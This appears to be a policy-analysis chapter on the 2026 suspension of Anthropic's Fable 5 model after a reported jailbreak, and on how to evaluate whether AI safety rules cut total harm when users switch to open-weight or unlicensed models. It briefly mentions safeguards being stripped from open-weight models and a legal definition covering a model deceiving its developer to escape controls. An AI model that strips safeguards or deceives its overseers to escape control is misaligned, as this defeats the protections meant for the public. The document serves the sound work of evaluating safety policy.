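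The directive did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic later said Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension did not prevent anyone from getting this particular capability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look harmless, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about it.

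The government let Mythos return first, to about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable returned with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

According to the newspaper Dawn, OpenAI accepted a different kind of restriction, agreeing to let the government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. This is closer to licensing users than to banning a product. Its effect is harder to study because there was no single day when existing users lost access.

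### What Fable's users did

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who used Fable during the three days it was available. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can record which model helped write a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Hua collected these records from the public website GitHub.

| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests per programmer per day |
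|---|---|---|
| Before release | None | 4.8 |
| Fable available | 82.3% | Not reported |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| 2–15 July | 26.9% | 5.2 |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the recorded work moved to another model from the same company. The programmers did not work less, and the quality of their work does not seem to have fallen. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3) relative to 8,908 programmers who had never used it, even though Fable had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test.

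Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, since over 90% of pull requests were accepted anyway and the programmers themselves accepted nearly all of them. It is better evidence about substitution, because it suggests that people found Opus 4.8 good enough for their ordinary work. But Hua could identify only Claude models. If a programmer did half her work with an OpenAI tool during those weeks, she would still appear in the last column, but Hua could not tell from the data where that work had gone.

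Only about a quarter of the pull requests named Fable after it returned. This may be partly because Hua chose programmers who had all tried Fable in its first three days, when curiosity was highest. Anthropic also capped weekly use of Fable and moved it to separate billing after 7 July, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension.

### Market shares on OpenRouter

Movement between companies is easier to see on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many suppliers. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The same article reports that the restrictions had increased interest in open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers cannot withdraw them.

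A share can fall without customers leaving. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates weekly use of closed models from four American companies, the same three plus xAI.

| Week beginning | Four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
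| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Use of the four companies' models almost tripled, while use of all other models grew nearly sixteenfold. Some customers probably switched, but the totals don't show how many did and how many were new customers who chose a cheaper model from the start.

The timing also rules out the suspension as the main cause of the decline. *Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares for June, which can be added to get the combined share of the three American companies.

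| Share of tokens in prompts | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| These three together | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

The three companies' share had already fallen to 33% in the week before Anthropic released Fable. It fell about three more points after the suspension, and the suspension could explain roughly that much at most, unless the share would otherwise have risen. These figures count only the text that users send to models, so they may not match Dawn's exactly. They imply a total of 29 trillion tokens for the week to 15 June, whereas Digital Today quotes a total of 47.1 trillion from OpenRouter itself.

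Users had been moving away from the American companies since January for several reasons. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the share of OpenRouter requests going to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% in January to 41% in June. Digital Today mentions that several American companies had replaced flat-rate subscriptions with other pricing plans. Tunguz, an investor, calculated ten days before the suspension that open-weight models already had 69% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. According to *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*, Google and OpenAI lost the most share among American companies between January and June, although the government withdrew only Anthropic's models.

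### GLM-5.2

*Quantitative Analysis* argues that Anthropic lost 3.1 points of market share to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the suspension, at about a tenth of Fable's price. By the last week of June, GLM had 6.7% of the tokens.

The post's data make this explanation doubtful. The 3.1 points are measured from the week of Fable's release, when many people were trying it. Counting from the week before, Anthropic lost 1.5 points, and its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens a week. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that no government had restricted, lost more share than Anthropic between the second and fourth weeks of June. GLM could have taken users from any of these companies.

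The daily figures suggest that people who lost Fable did not go straight to GLM, because its use did not rise on 13 June. The older GLM-5.1 handled 42 billion tokens that Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. Its use jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, which took over most of the traffic within three days. Launches often bring a surge of testing, as Tunguz notes, so GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users anyway. The suspension may have made developers keener to try it, but the data cannot show by how much, because Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide, leaving no country where it stayed available for comparison.

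A suspension could affect buyers' plans for longer than it affects traffic. Oren Michels, who runs a software company, told Dawn that no one now buys from only one AI supplier. A firm that fears another suspension has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, even if it prefers a closed one.

### Why OpenRouter does not represent all users

OpenRouter's figures understate the use of closed models because they leave out firms that buy directly from a developer and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps. They also understate the use of open-weight models because they leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most people, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

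Vercel (2026), which runs another such service, reports that Anthropic had 32% of the tokens there in June, far above its share on OpenRouter, and 61% of the spending. Open-weight models had 29% of the tokens, up from 11% in April, but less than 4% of the spending. The trend is the same on OpenRouter, but open models had higher shares there, with about 48% of the tokens and 15% of the spending in mid-April, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026).

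Token counts are a poor measure of how much work people do with each model, because some models use more tokens than others for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2 at about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 at 16,000. If developers moved half their tasks from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 would account for 72% of the tokens but only 50% of the tasks. An evaluator who counted tokens would overstate the movement to open-weight models by nearly half.

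### How close the substitutes are

Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Clark (2026), in *The Open Weight Models that Matter*, puts the gap at three to six months and says it has been steady for over 18 months. He was writing for OpenRouter, which sells access to these models. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months.

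The gap can be much smaller on particular tests. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July and promised to publish its files. The model scored about the same on one general index as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, but was still behind Fable. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Code at detecting vulnerabilities in a test by the security company Semgrep. That skill is useful to both attackers and defenders.

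A gap in test scores may matter little to ordinary users, since the programmers in Hua's study accepted about as much work with the weaker model. It might matter more to someone attempting a difficult cyberattack, because the weaker model may be unable to do the task at all.

Moving to another supplier also takes effort. Taboga's list of obstacles includes lost conversation history, new security permissions and tools that a firm has built around one company's model. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found that users would pay more for a better or more reliable model. The changes in 2026 show that these obstacles delay switching but do not prevent it. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved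 all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

A shortage of computing capacity can also limit switching. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computers to serve them. If a government withdrew a much more popular model, the alternatives might not be able to serve everyone at first.

### The displacement argument

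A user who moves from Fable to Opus 4.8 is still subject to Anthropic's filters and monitoring. Casper and colleagues explain that someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and retrain it to answer dangerous requests, and that nobody can reliably recall the copies. They report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) uses this difference to argue against access restrictions. He mainly opposes limits on open-weight models, but the reasoning also applies to closed ones. If people cannot use an advanced model legally, he argues, they will turn to unapproved tools, foreign suppliers or smuggled hardware, where there is less oversight. The restriction may then reduce what authorities can see more than it reduces the danger.

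Gomes distinguishes three policies. Restricting a model without offering an approved alternative hides the most activity from oversight. Adding a monitored, affordable alternative keeps more of it visible, though some people will still evade the rule. He prefers a third policy, which leaves models open and puts the checks in the chips that run them.

Two examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. A single employee is enough to put a firm in that group, so the figure does not show how much use the bans prevented. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of that period was $44 billion. There were surely other smugglers,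 but smuggled chips usually cost more and take longer to arrive, which is part of what export controls are meant to achieve.

The June suspension is closest to Gomes's second policy, because Opus 4.8 remained available from the same company. The programmers Hua studied mostly switched to that model, as Gomes would predict. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government withdrew every advanced closed model at once.

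### Why a weaker substitute can still reduce harm

Whether displacement increases harm depends on how well the restricted model was protected. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. If it had no safeguards, 20 of them would succeed, compared with 8 if they all used an open-weight alternative with its safeguards removed. After a government withdraws the first model, half of the 100 try the alternative, so 4 succeed, and the others give up. The withdrawal therefore increases harm only if the first model's safeguards would have kept the number who succeeded below 4.

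| Attempts blocked by the restricted model's safeguards | Successes before withdrawal | Successes after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 4 |

Withdrawing a model helps if its safeguards are weak but backfires if they are strong. This is the same break-even calculation as for substitution, applied to a model that already has the safeguard. Anthropic and the government could reach opposite conclusions about Fable because Anthropic thought the model's safeguards were very strong, while the government thought someone had found a way round them.

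The last row of the table also assumes that people would keep using a model that nearly always refuses them when they could download a more helpful one for free. An attacker who knew about both would already be using the open-weight model, so restricting the protected one would not make him more dangerous. If the protected model were his best option, losing it would make him less dangerous. Displacement can therefore increase deliberate harm only among people who used the protected model out of ignorance or convenience, unless the restriction also improves the alternatives. That could happen if many ordinary customers also switched and paid for better alternatives, much as illegal drug markets grew after OxyContin was reformulated.

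Some would-be attackers will also find the alternative too much trouble. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied an online forum for people who run open models on their own computers. A steep learning curve and worse performance put off even some enthusiasts. Others came for privacy, independence from suppliers or freedom from refusals, the last of which would also appeal to malicious users. The discussions end in January 2025, and running a model has become easier since. Users can also reach many open-weight models through a website without installing anything.

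Delaying access to a model has some value even if everyone eventually gets an equally capable one. Suppose a new model can exploit a set of software flaws, and defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers must wait five months for an equally capable open-weight model, 59% of the flaws will be left (0.9⁵ = 0.59). A 19-day suspension would leave about 94%. The benefit depends on defenders fixing flaws during the delay, which is easier if they can use the restricted model themselves. Restoring access to Mythos for critical-infrastructure organizations before the public was consistent with helping defenders in this way.

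### Malicious users

All the usage data from June describe either ordinary users or totals that don't separate malicious users from everyone else. Even perfect data on tokens would not show what the malicious users had done. If one in 10,000 OpenRouter users were malicious and all of them moved from Fable to an open-weight model, market shares would change by about 0.01 percentage points, assuming they used as many tokens as everyone else. By comparison, MiniMax's share changed by about 4 points from one week to the next without any restriction.

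Researchers also cannot assume that malicious users behave like Hua's programmers. A programmer who loses Fable wants another model that writes good code, such as Opus 4.8. Someone who had been using a jailbreak wants a model that will comply, so another closed model with similar safeguards may not help. He might also be more willing to accept a difficult installation or a slower model.

A developer can detect some misuse on its own service. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to find and study jailbreaks, but it gets no such records from a model someone else has downloaded. During the suspension, the number of attacks Anthropic detected through Fable would have fallen to zero whether the attackers had given up or moved to an unmonitored model.

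## Designing a population-level evaluation of an AI safety rule

A developer can't see misuse that moves to another company's model, so an evaluator has to plan from the start to look for harm elsewhere. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI rules often push harm into places with weaker monitoring, so harm appears to fall in the regulated area while it grows outside. The paper offers no data, and the effect could be large, small or absent for any particular rule.

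A hypothetical rule requires developers of advanced models to hold a licence and to fit every licensed model with a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computers. People can still download open-weight models or use unlicensed foreign services.

### What to decide before looking at the data

The evaluator should write down the population, the harm, the comparison and the period before seeing any results, because each choice can change the answer.

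The population is everyone who would have used a licensed model if the rule did not exist, whether or not they use one now. A study of licensed developers' current customers would miss the people who stopped using licensed models, who may be the most dangerous.

The evaluation should count break-ins in which the victim loses money, data or the use of a computer. Blocked requests are a poor substitute, since they show how often the filter is triggered but not whether it prevented any attacks. The count should include break-ins carried out without AI, because someone who loses access to a model may go back to older tools.

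The evaluation should compare the number of break-ins under the rule with the number that would have happened over the same period without it. Last year's number may be very different, since both models and attackers improve. Some developers would also filter these requests voluntarily, so the evaluation should count only the protection the rule adds.

The length of the evaluation period matters because the alternatives to the models covered by the rule change. Someone who switches to an open-weight model in the first month may find it much weaker than the one he left, but a year later open-weight models may have caught up. An evaluator could commit in advance to reporting results after 3, 12 and 24 months, since choosing the date afterwards would make it easy to pick the most flattering one.

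### A worked calculation

Suppose users of licensed models would cause 1,000 break-ins a year without the rule. Under the rule, 5% of users stop using models and 10% move to unlicensed ones, where each causes 2.5 times as much harm as before. The other 85% stay, and the filter prevents 60% of the break-ins they would have caused. If all users are alike, each group's share of the 1,000 break-ins equals its share of the users.

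| Users | Incidents without the rule | Incidents with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay (85%) | 850 | 340 |
| Stop (5%) | 50 | 0 |
| Move (10%) | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 |

Total incidents fall by 41%, from 1,000 to 590. Licensed developers would report a 66% fall, from 1,000 to 340, because they can't see the 250 incidents on other models. Their figure overstates the reduction, but the actual reduction is still large.

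But users differ. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious and that these users cause 900 of the 1,000 incidents. Half of them stay and half move. Everyone else behaves as before and causes the other 100 incidents. Let k be the harm a mover causes after moving divided by the harm they caused before. In the first version, k was 2.5.

| Users | Incidents without the rule | Incidents with the rule |
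|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stay | 85 | 34 |
| Ordinary, stop | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary, move | 10 | 10k |
| Malicious, stay | 450 | 180 |
| Malicious, move | 450 | 450k |
| Total | 1,000 | 214 + 460k |

The result now depends on k.

| k | Total incidents | Change | Incidents on licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 582 | −42% | 214 |
| 1.7 | about 1,000 | about 0 | 214 |
| 2.5 | 1,364 | +36% | 214 |

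Licensed developers would report the same 79% fall in every row. The share of users who move has hardly changed, from 10% when all users were alike to 10.004% now. But at a k of 2.5, the rule has gone from preventing 410 incidents to adding 364.

The average diversion rate is uninformative here because it counts people, while the total depends on how much harm those people were doing. If S is the share of the original harm caused by users who stay, M is the share caused by users who move, and e is the share of incidents the filter prevents, the rule breaks even when

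k = (1 − (1 − e) × S) ÷ M

When all users are alike, M is 0.10 and movers would have to become 6.6 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. When the malicious group is included, M is 0.46 and the threshold drops to 1.7 times. At a k of 2.5, there would be 21 more incidents if 20% of ordinary users moved instead of 10%, and 189 more if 60% of malicious users moved instead of 50%.

A k of 2.5 is pessimistic for malicious users, because someone who knew of a much more useful unlicensed model would probably have switched to it before the rule took effect. Unless the rule also leads to better alternatives, k is more likely to be below 1.

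The 60% may be optimistic, because the malicious users who stay could be the ones who know how to get round filters. If the filter prevented only 20% of their incidents, the total would be 394 + 460k, and the rule would break even when k is about 1.3.

A survey of users would not settle these questions, because a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one malicious user, who would be unlikely to answer honestly.

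### The data and who holds them

No single organization has all the data for this calculation.

| Data | Who holds them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use of each licensed model, and blocked requests | The developer and cloud companies that resell access | One person can have several accounts |
| Use of unlicensed models through a website | Hosting companies and services such as OpenRouter | Many are abroad |
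| Downloads of open-weight models | Sites that distribute the files | Downloads do not show use |
| Incident reports | Regulators and public databases | Definitions differ |
| Losses to victims | Police, banks, insurers, hospitals and the victims | Few know whether the attacker used AI |

Developers have the most detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that investigators need, all of which developers can collect for their own systems. Regulators will hold some of this information, but outside researchers may not be able to see it. California's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, takes reports of critical safety incidents in confidence.

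Records of open-weight models are much less detailed. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one site. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download the same files repeatedly and one copy on a server can answer thousands of people.

Victims' losses are therefore the most important data. They are the only records in the table that could show whether there were 582 incidents or 1,364, because victims lose money whichever model the thief used.

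The drawback is that AI-assisted break-ins may be a small part of the total. If AI helped with 1,000 of 20,000 break-ins a year, a 41% fall in the AI-assisted ones would reduce the total by only 2%. An unrelated change in crime could easily hide that. Investigators could get a less noisy estimate by examining a random sample of break-ins for signs of AI use, although skilled attackers may leave few signs.

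### A common definition of an incident

Laws and databases define AI incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. The EU's AI Act covers events that have led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers fewer kinds of harm, but it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. New York has adopted California's definition. The public AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms.

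A break-in that cost one company $10 million might count as serious harm to property in Europe, but it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California, where the term means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An evaluator who relied on SB 53 reports could therefore find no incidents before or after the rule, even if the hypothetical filter had prevented hundreds of break-ins.

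Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If one criminal uses the same trick against 300 companies, a database might record one incident and an insurer 300. The evaluator could count both victims and campaigns, as long as the counting method stays the same throughout.

News reports are a poor solution to this problem. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. The researchers then used each source to classify every month by how serious the incident problem was, for example as rare or rapidly expanding. The classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected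 by chance.

California also makes these companies report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore calculate incidents per mile, which appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, though the fall was not statistically significant. They had no comparable measure of exposure for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), so they used the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools. That number gives some indication of interest but is a weak measure of use.

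### Why recorded incidents can rise when harm falls

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a reporting system for harmful events as a critical first step towards weighing the benefits and costs of regulation. But a new duty to report can by itself greatly increase the number of recorded incidents.

For example, the GDPR made companies report serious breaches of personal data from late May 2018. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, received 367 reports in April, 657 in May and 1,792 in June, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes its 2017/2018 annual report*. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO publishes first annual report since GDPR's implementation* reports that the annual number rose from 3,311 to 13,840. It is very unlikely that breaches themselves suddenly quadrupled, so most of the increase must have come from companies reporting breaches they would previously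 have kept to themselves.

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the share reported. Suppose the AI rule cuts break-ins from 1,000 to 590, while a new reporting duty raises the share reported from 10% to 40%. Recorded break-ins would more than double, from 100 to 236, even though actual break-ins fell by 41%.

One company's practices can have the same effect. NCMEC, an American child-protection organization that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, counts 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025 on its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and contained no information NCMEC could act on.

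Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of the year after scanning its model training data for matches with known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that its loose matching threshold produced many false positives. But the reporting form had only one box for generative AI, so these reports looked the same as reports of newly generated images. News articles and a senator's press release presented the figures as a surge in AI-generated abuse.

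The problem may well have grown, but we can't tell by how much from the totals, even after leaving out Amazon's reports. About 400,000 reports remain for 2025, but more than 133,000 of them contain no explanation of how anyone used AI, and only about 7,000 clearly concern people generating or possessing AI-made material.

The simplest remedy is to start the reporting duty at least a year before the filter becomes compulsory, with the same form and definition throughout. Any comparison group needs the same duty. Insurance claims are a useful check, because a duty on AI developers gives victims no new reason to claim.

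### Staged start dates and size thresholds

A government could require the largest developers to use the filter from January and the others from July. The evaluator would compare the two groups during the first half of the year.

Users who move from the first group to the second would make the filter's effect look larger than it is, just as movement into a neighbouring area does. Combining the two groups fixes this if everyone who moves goes to another licensed developer, so staged dates are useful for measuring switching among licensed models. But people who move to an open-weight model are missing from both groups, and they would still be missing after the July start date.

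Another option is to compare developers just above a legal size threshold with those just below it, assuming they are otherwise similar. This works best with hundreds of firms that cannot choose their side of the threshold, and less well with a handful of developers that can adjust the size of their training runs. Users blocked by a model just above the threshold may also switch to one just below it, which exaggerates the filter's effect in the same way. The comparison could still show whether the rule delays releases or raises costs for companies near the threshold, but it would reveal much less about the largest developers, whose models account for most use.

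### Differences between states

Comparing states worked fairly well for helmet and seat-belt laws because injuries usually happened where the law applied. It would work less well for an AI safety rule because an attacker in Illinois can break into a computer in Ohio or Japan.

Suppose Illinois alone required the filter, and the rule cut the harm done by users in Illinois by 41%. Illinois has a little under 4% of the American population. If its users had caused a proportionate share of the harm, with victims spread evenly across the country, break-ins would fall by about 1.6% in every state. Comparing Illinois with its neighbours would therefore not detect the rule's effect.

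The comparison also fails if developers find it easier to add the filter everywhere than to run a separate version for Illinois, because both groups of states would then have it. If developers did run separate versions, a user in Illinois could use a VPN to reach the unfiltered one.

State comparisons can still measure local effects, such as how many residents use licensed models and how many businesses stop using them. To measure harm to strangers, the evaluator would need to know where the attackers were, and police often don't find that out.

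Comparing countries reduces some of these problems, but open-weight models are available almost everywhere, and a worldwide withdrawal like that of Fable 5 leaves no unaffected country for comparison.

### Randomized rollout of a filter

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by switching on a new filter for a randomly chosen half of its accounts. The two halves would be similar at the start, and any news about AI would affect both equally. This would test the filter itself among real users, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues tested how access to models without such filters affected novices.

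A company could introduce the filter in stages and choose at random which accounts get it first. This is easier to defend than leaving half the accounts without a filter that the developer believes will work, because a company often needs several weeks anyway to check that a filter does not block legitimate work.

A trial can also focus on the users most likely to be malicious. Suppose a developer has a million accounts and, before the trial, has flagged 100 as probably malicious. About 50 would get the filter. If 25 of those became inactive, compared with 5 of the other 50, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The result would apply only to the kind of malicious user that the developer can detect.

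*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways such a trial can go wrong. People in the control group may use AI tools that the researchers did not intend, members of one group may help members of the other, and the developer may update the model partway through. The guidelines recommend keeping the model version fixed and choosing the unit of randomization to match how people affect one another. For a safety rule, that means assigning whole organizations, or all accounts that share payment details, because a blocked user could otherwise log in to a second account.

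Even a well-run trial would not measure the population effect, because the developer could not follow users who left and so could not estimate k. A partial rollout also leaves users with different alternatives than a full mandate would. During the trial, a blocked user's easiest option may be an unfiltered account with the same company. Once every licensed model has the filter, that option disappears and more people may move to unlicensed models.

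The evaluator could combine the trial with victims' data from before and after a sudden national start date. The trial would estimate how well the filter works and how many suspected attackers leave, while the national data would show whether total harm fell. Comparing kinds of harm instead of places would also help. If the filter covers computer break-ins but not investment scams, break-ins should fall relative to scams after the start date. This comparison works despite movement across borders, but it would overstate the benefit if hackers turned to scams.

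### Precursors of catastrophe

Catastrophes are too rare for any of these designs to measure an effect on them directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore do very little to show which rate was right, let alone whether a filter had reduced the risk.

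Evaluators can instead count precursors, which are events that must happen, or often happen, on the way to a catastrophe. For biological misuse, these might include serious attempts to get a model's help making a dangerous virus, or suspicious DNA orders by people who had made such attempts.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules that require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat near misses as information about risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The incident-reporting indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether reporting covers near misses and whether officials have published records of the specific incidents they handled.

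It is difficult to estimate the risk of catastrophe from precursors such as serious attempts. Suppose there are 200 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The annual risk is about 2%. If a filter reduces the number of attempts to 80 and the chance per attempt stays the same, the risk falls to 0.8%. But the filter may mostly stop amateurs who would have failed anyway. If the remaining 80 attempts have an average chance of 1 in 4,000, the annual risk is still about 2%, even though the number of attempts has fallen by 60%.

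The evaluator should record how far each attempt got and how skilled the person seemed to be. A fall in advanced attempts is much better evidence of reduced danger than a fall in all attempts. It is still incomplete, because people who could report attempts may never see those made with downloaded models. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded near misses while the danger falls.

### Expert forecasts and scenario models

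Experts can estimate the effect of a safeguard when nobody can observe it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions by 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters of the risk of an epidemic in 2028, with and without various AI capabilities and protective measures. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they thought that measures including AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk almost back to its baseline. This forecast covers the measures combined, so it does not show how much AI safeguards would achieve without DNA screening.

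Such estimates show what informed people believe, and some of those people forecast better than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalists with a strong forecasting record predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. This is a reason not to rely only on specialists, though predicting one trial is very different from predicting an epidemic.

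The same forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success, the chance of an outbreak would only double. This could be because a quarter of the original risk comes from people like the novices. Making that quarter five times as large and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. Other explanations are possible, but the forecasters did not assume that the population effect would equal the individual effect.

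For the hypothetical filter, an evaluator could ask experts three separate questions to see where they disagree: how many malicious users would move, how well the filter would work on those who stayed, and how harmful the movers would become. The evaluator could also ask the experts to forecast something measurable within a year, such as the share of AI use on unlicensed models, and then give more weight to those who got it right.

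A scenario model combines such estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of each type of cyberattack without AI, then how AI changes that risk. Its model is a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities so that a change in one alters the probabilities of others. The model separates AI's effect on how well attacks work from its effects on their number and targets. An evaluator could add a branch for people who move to unlicensed models and vary k within it.

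This kind of model can show which uncertainty matters most. In the worked example, it would show that better information about k is far more useful than a precise count of the ordinary users who leave. The model can also rule out claims that contradict their own assumptions, but running it more times cannot confirm that those assumptions are right.

Simulations that use language models in place of people need particular care. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite short stories about AI harms as if various policies were in force. A second model, trained to match ordinary people's ratings, then judged how severe and widespread the harm in each story was. The 31 possible actions against political manipulation can be combined in more than 2 billion ways, so a quick way to find promising combinations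 is useful. But Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. A story in which a filter stops an attacker can score well even if a real attacker would have downloaded another model.
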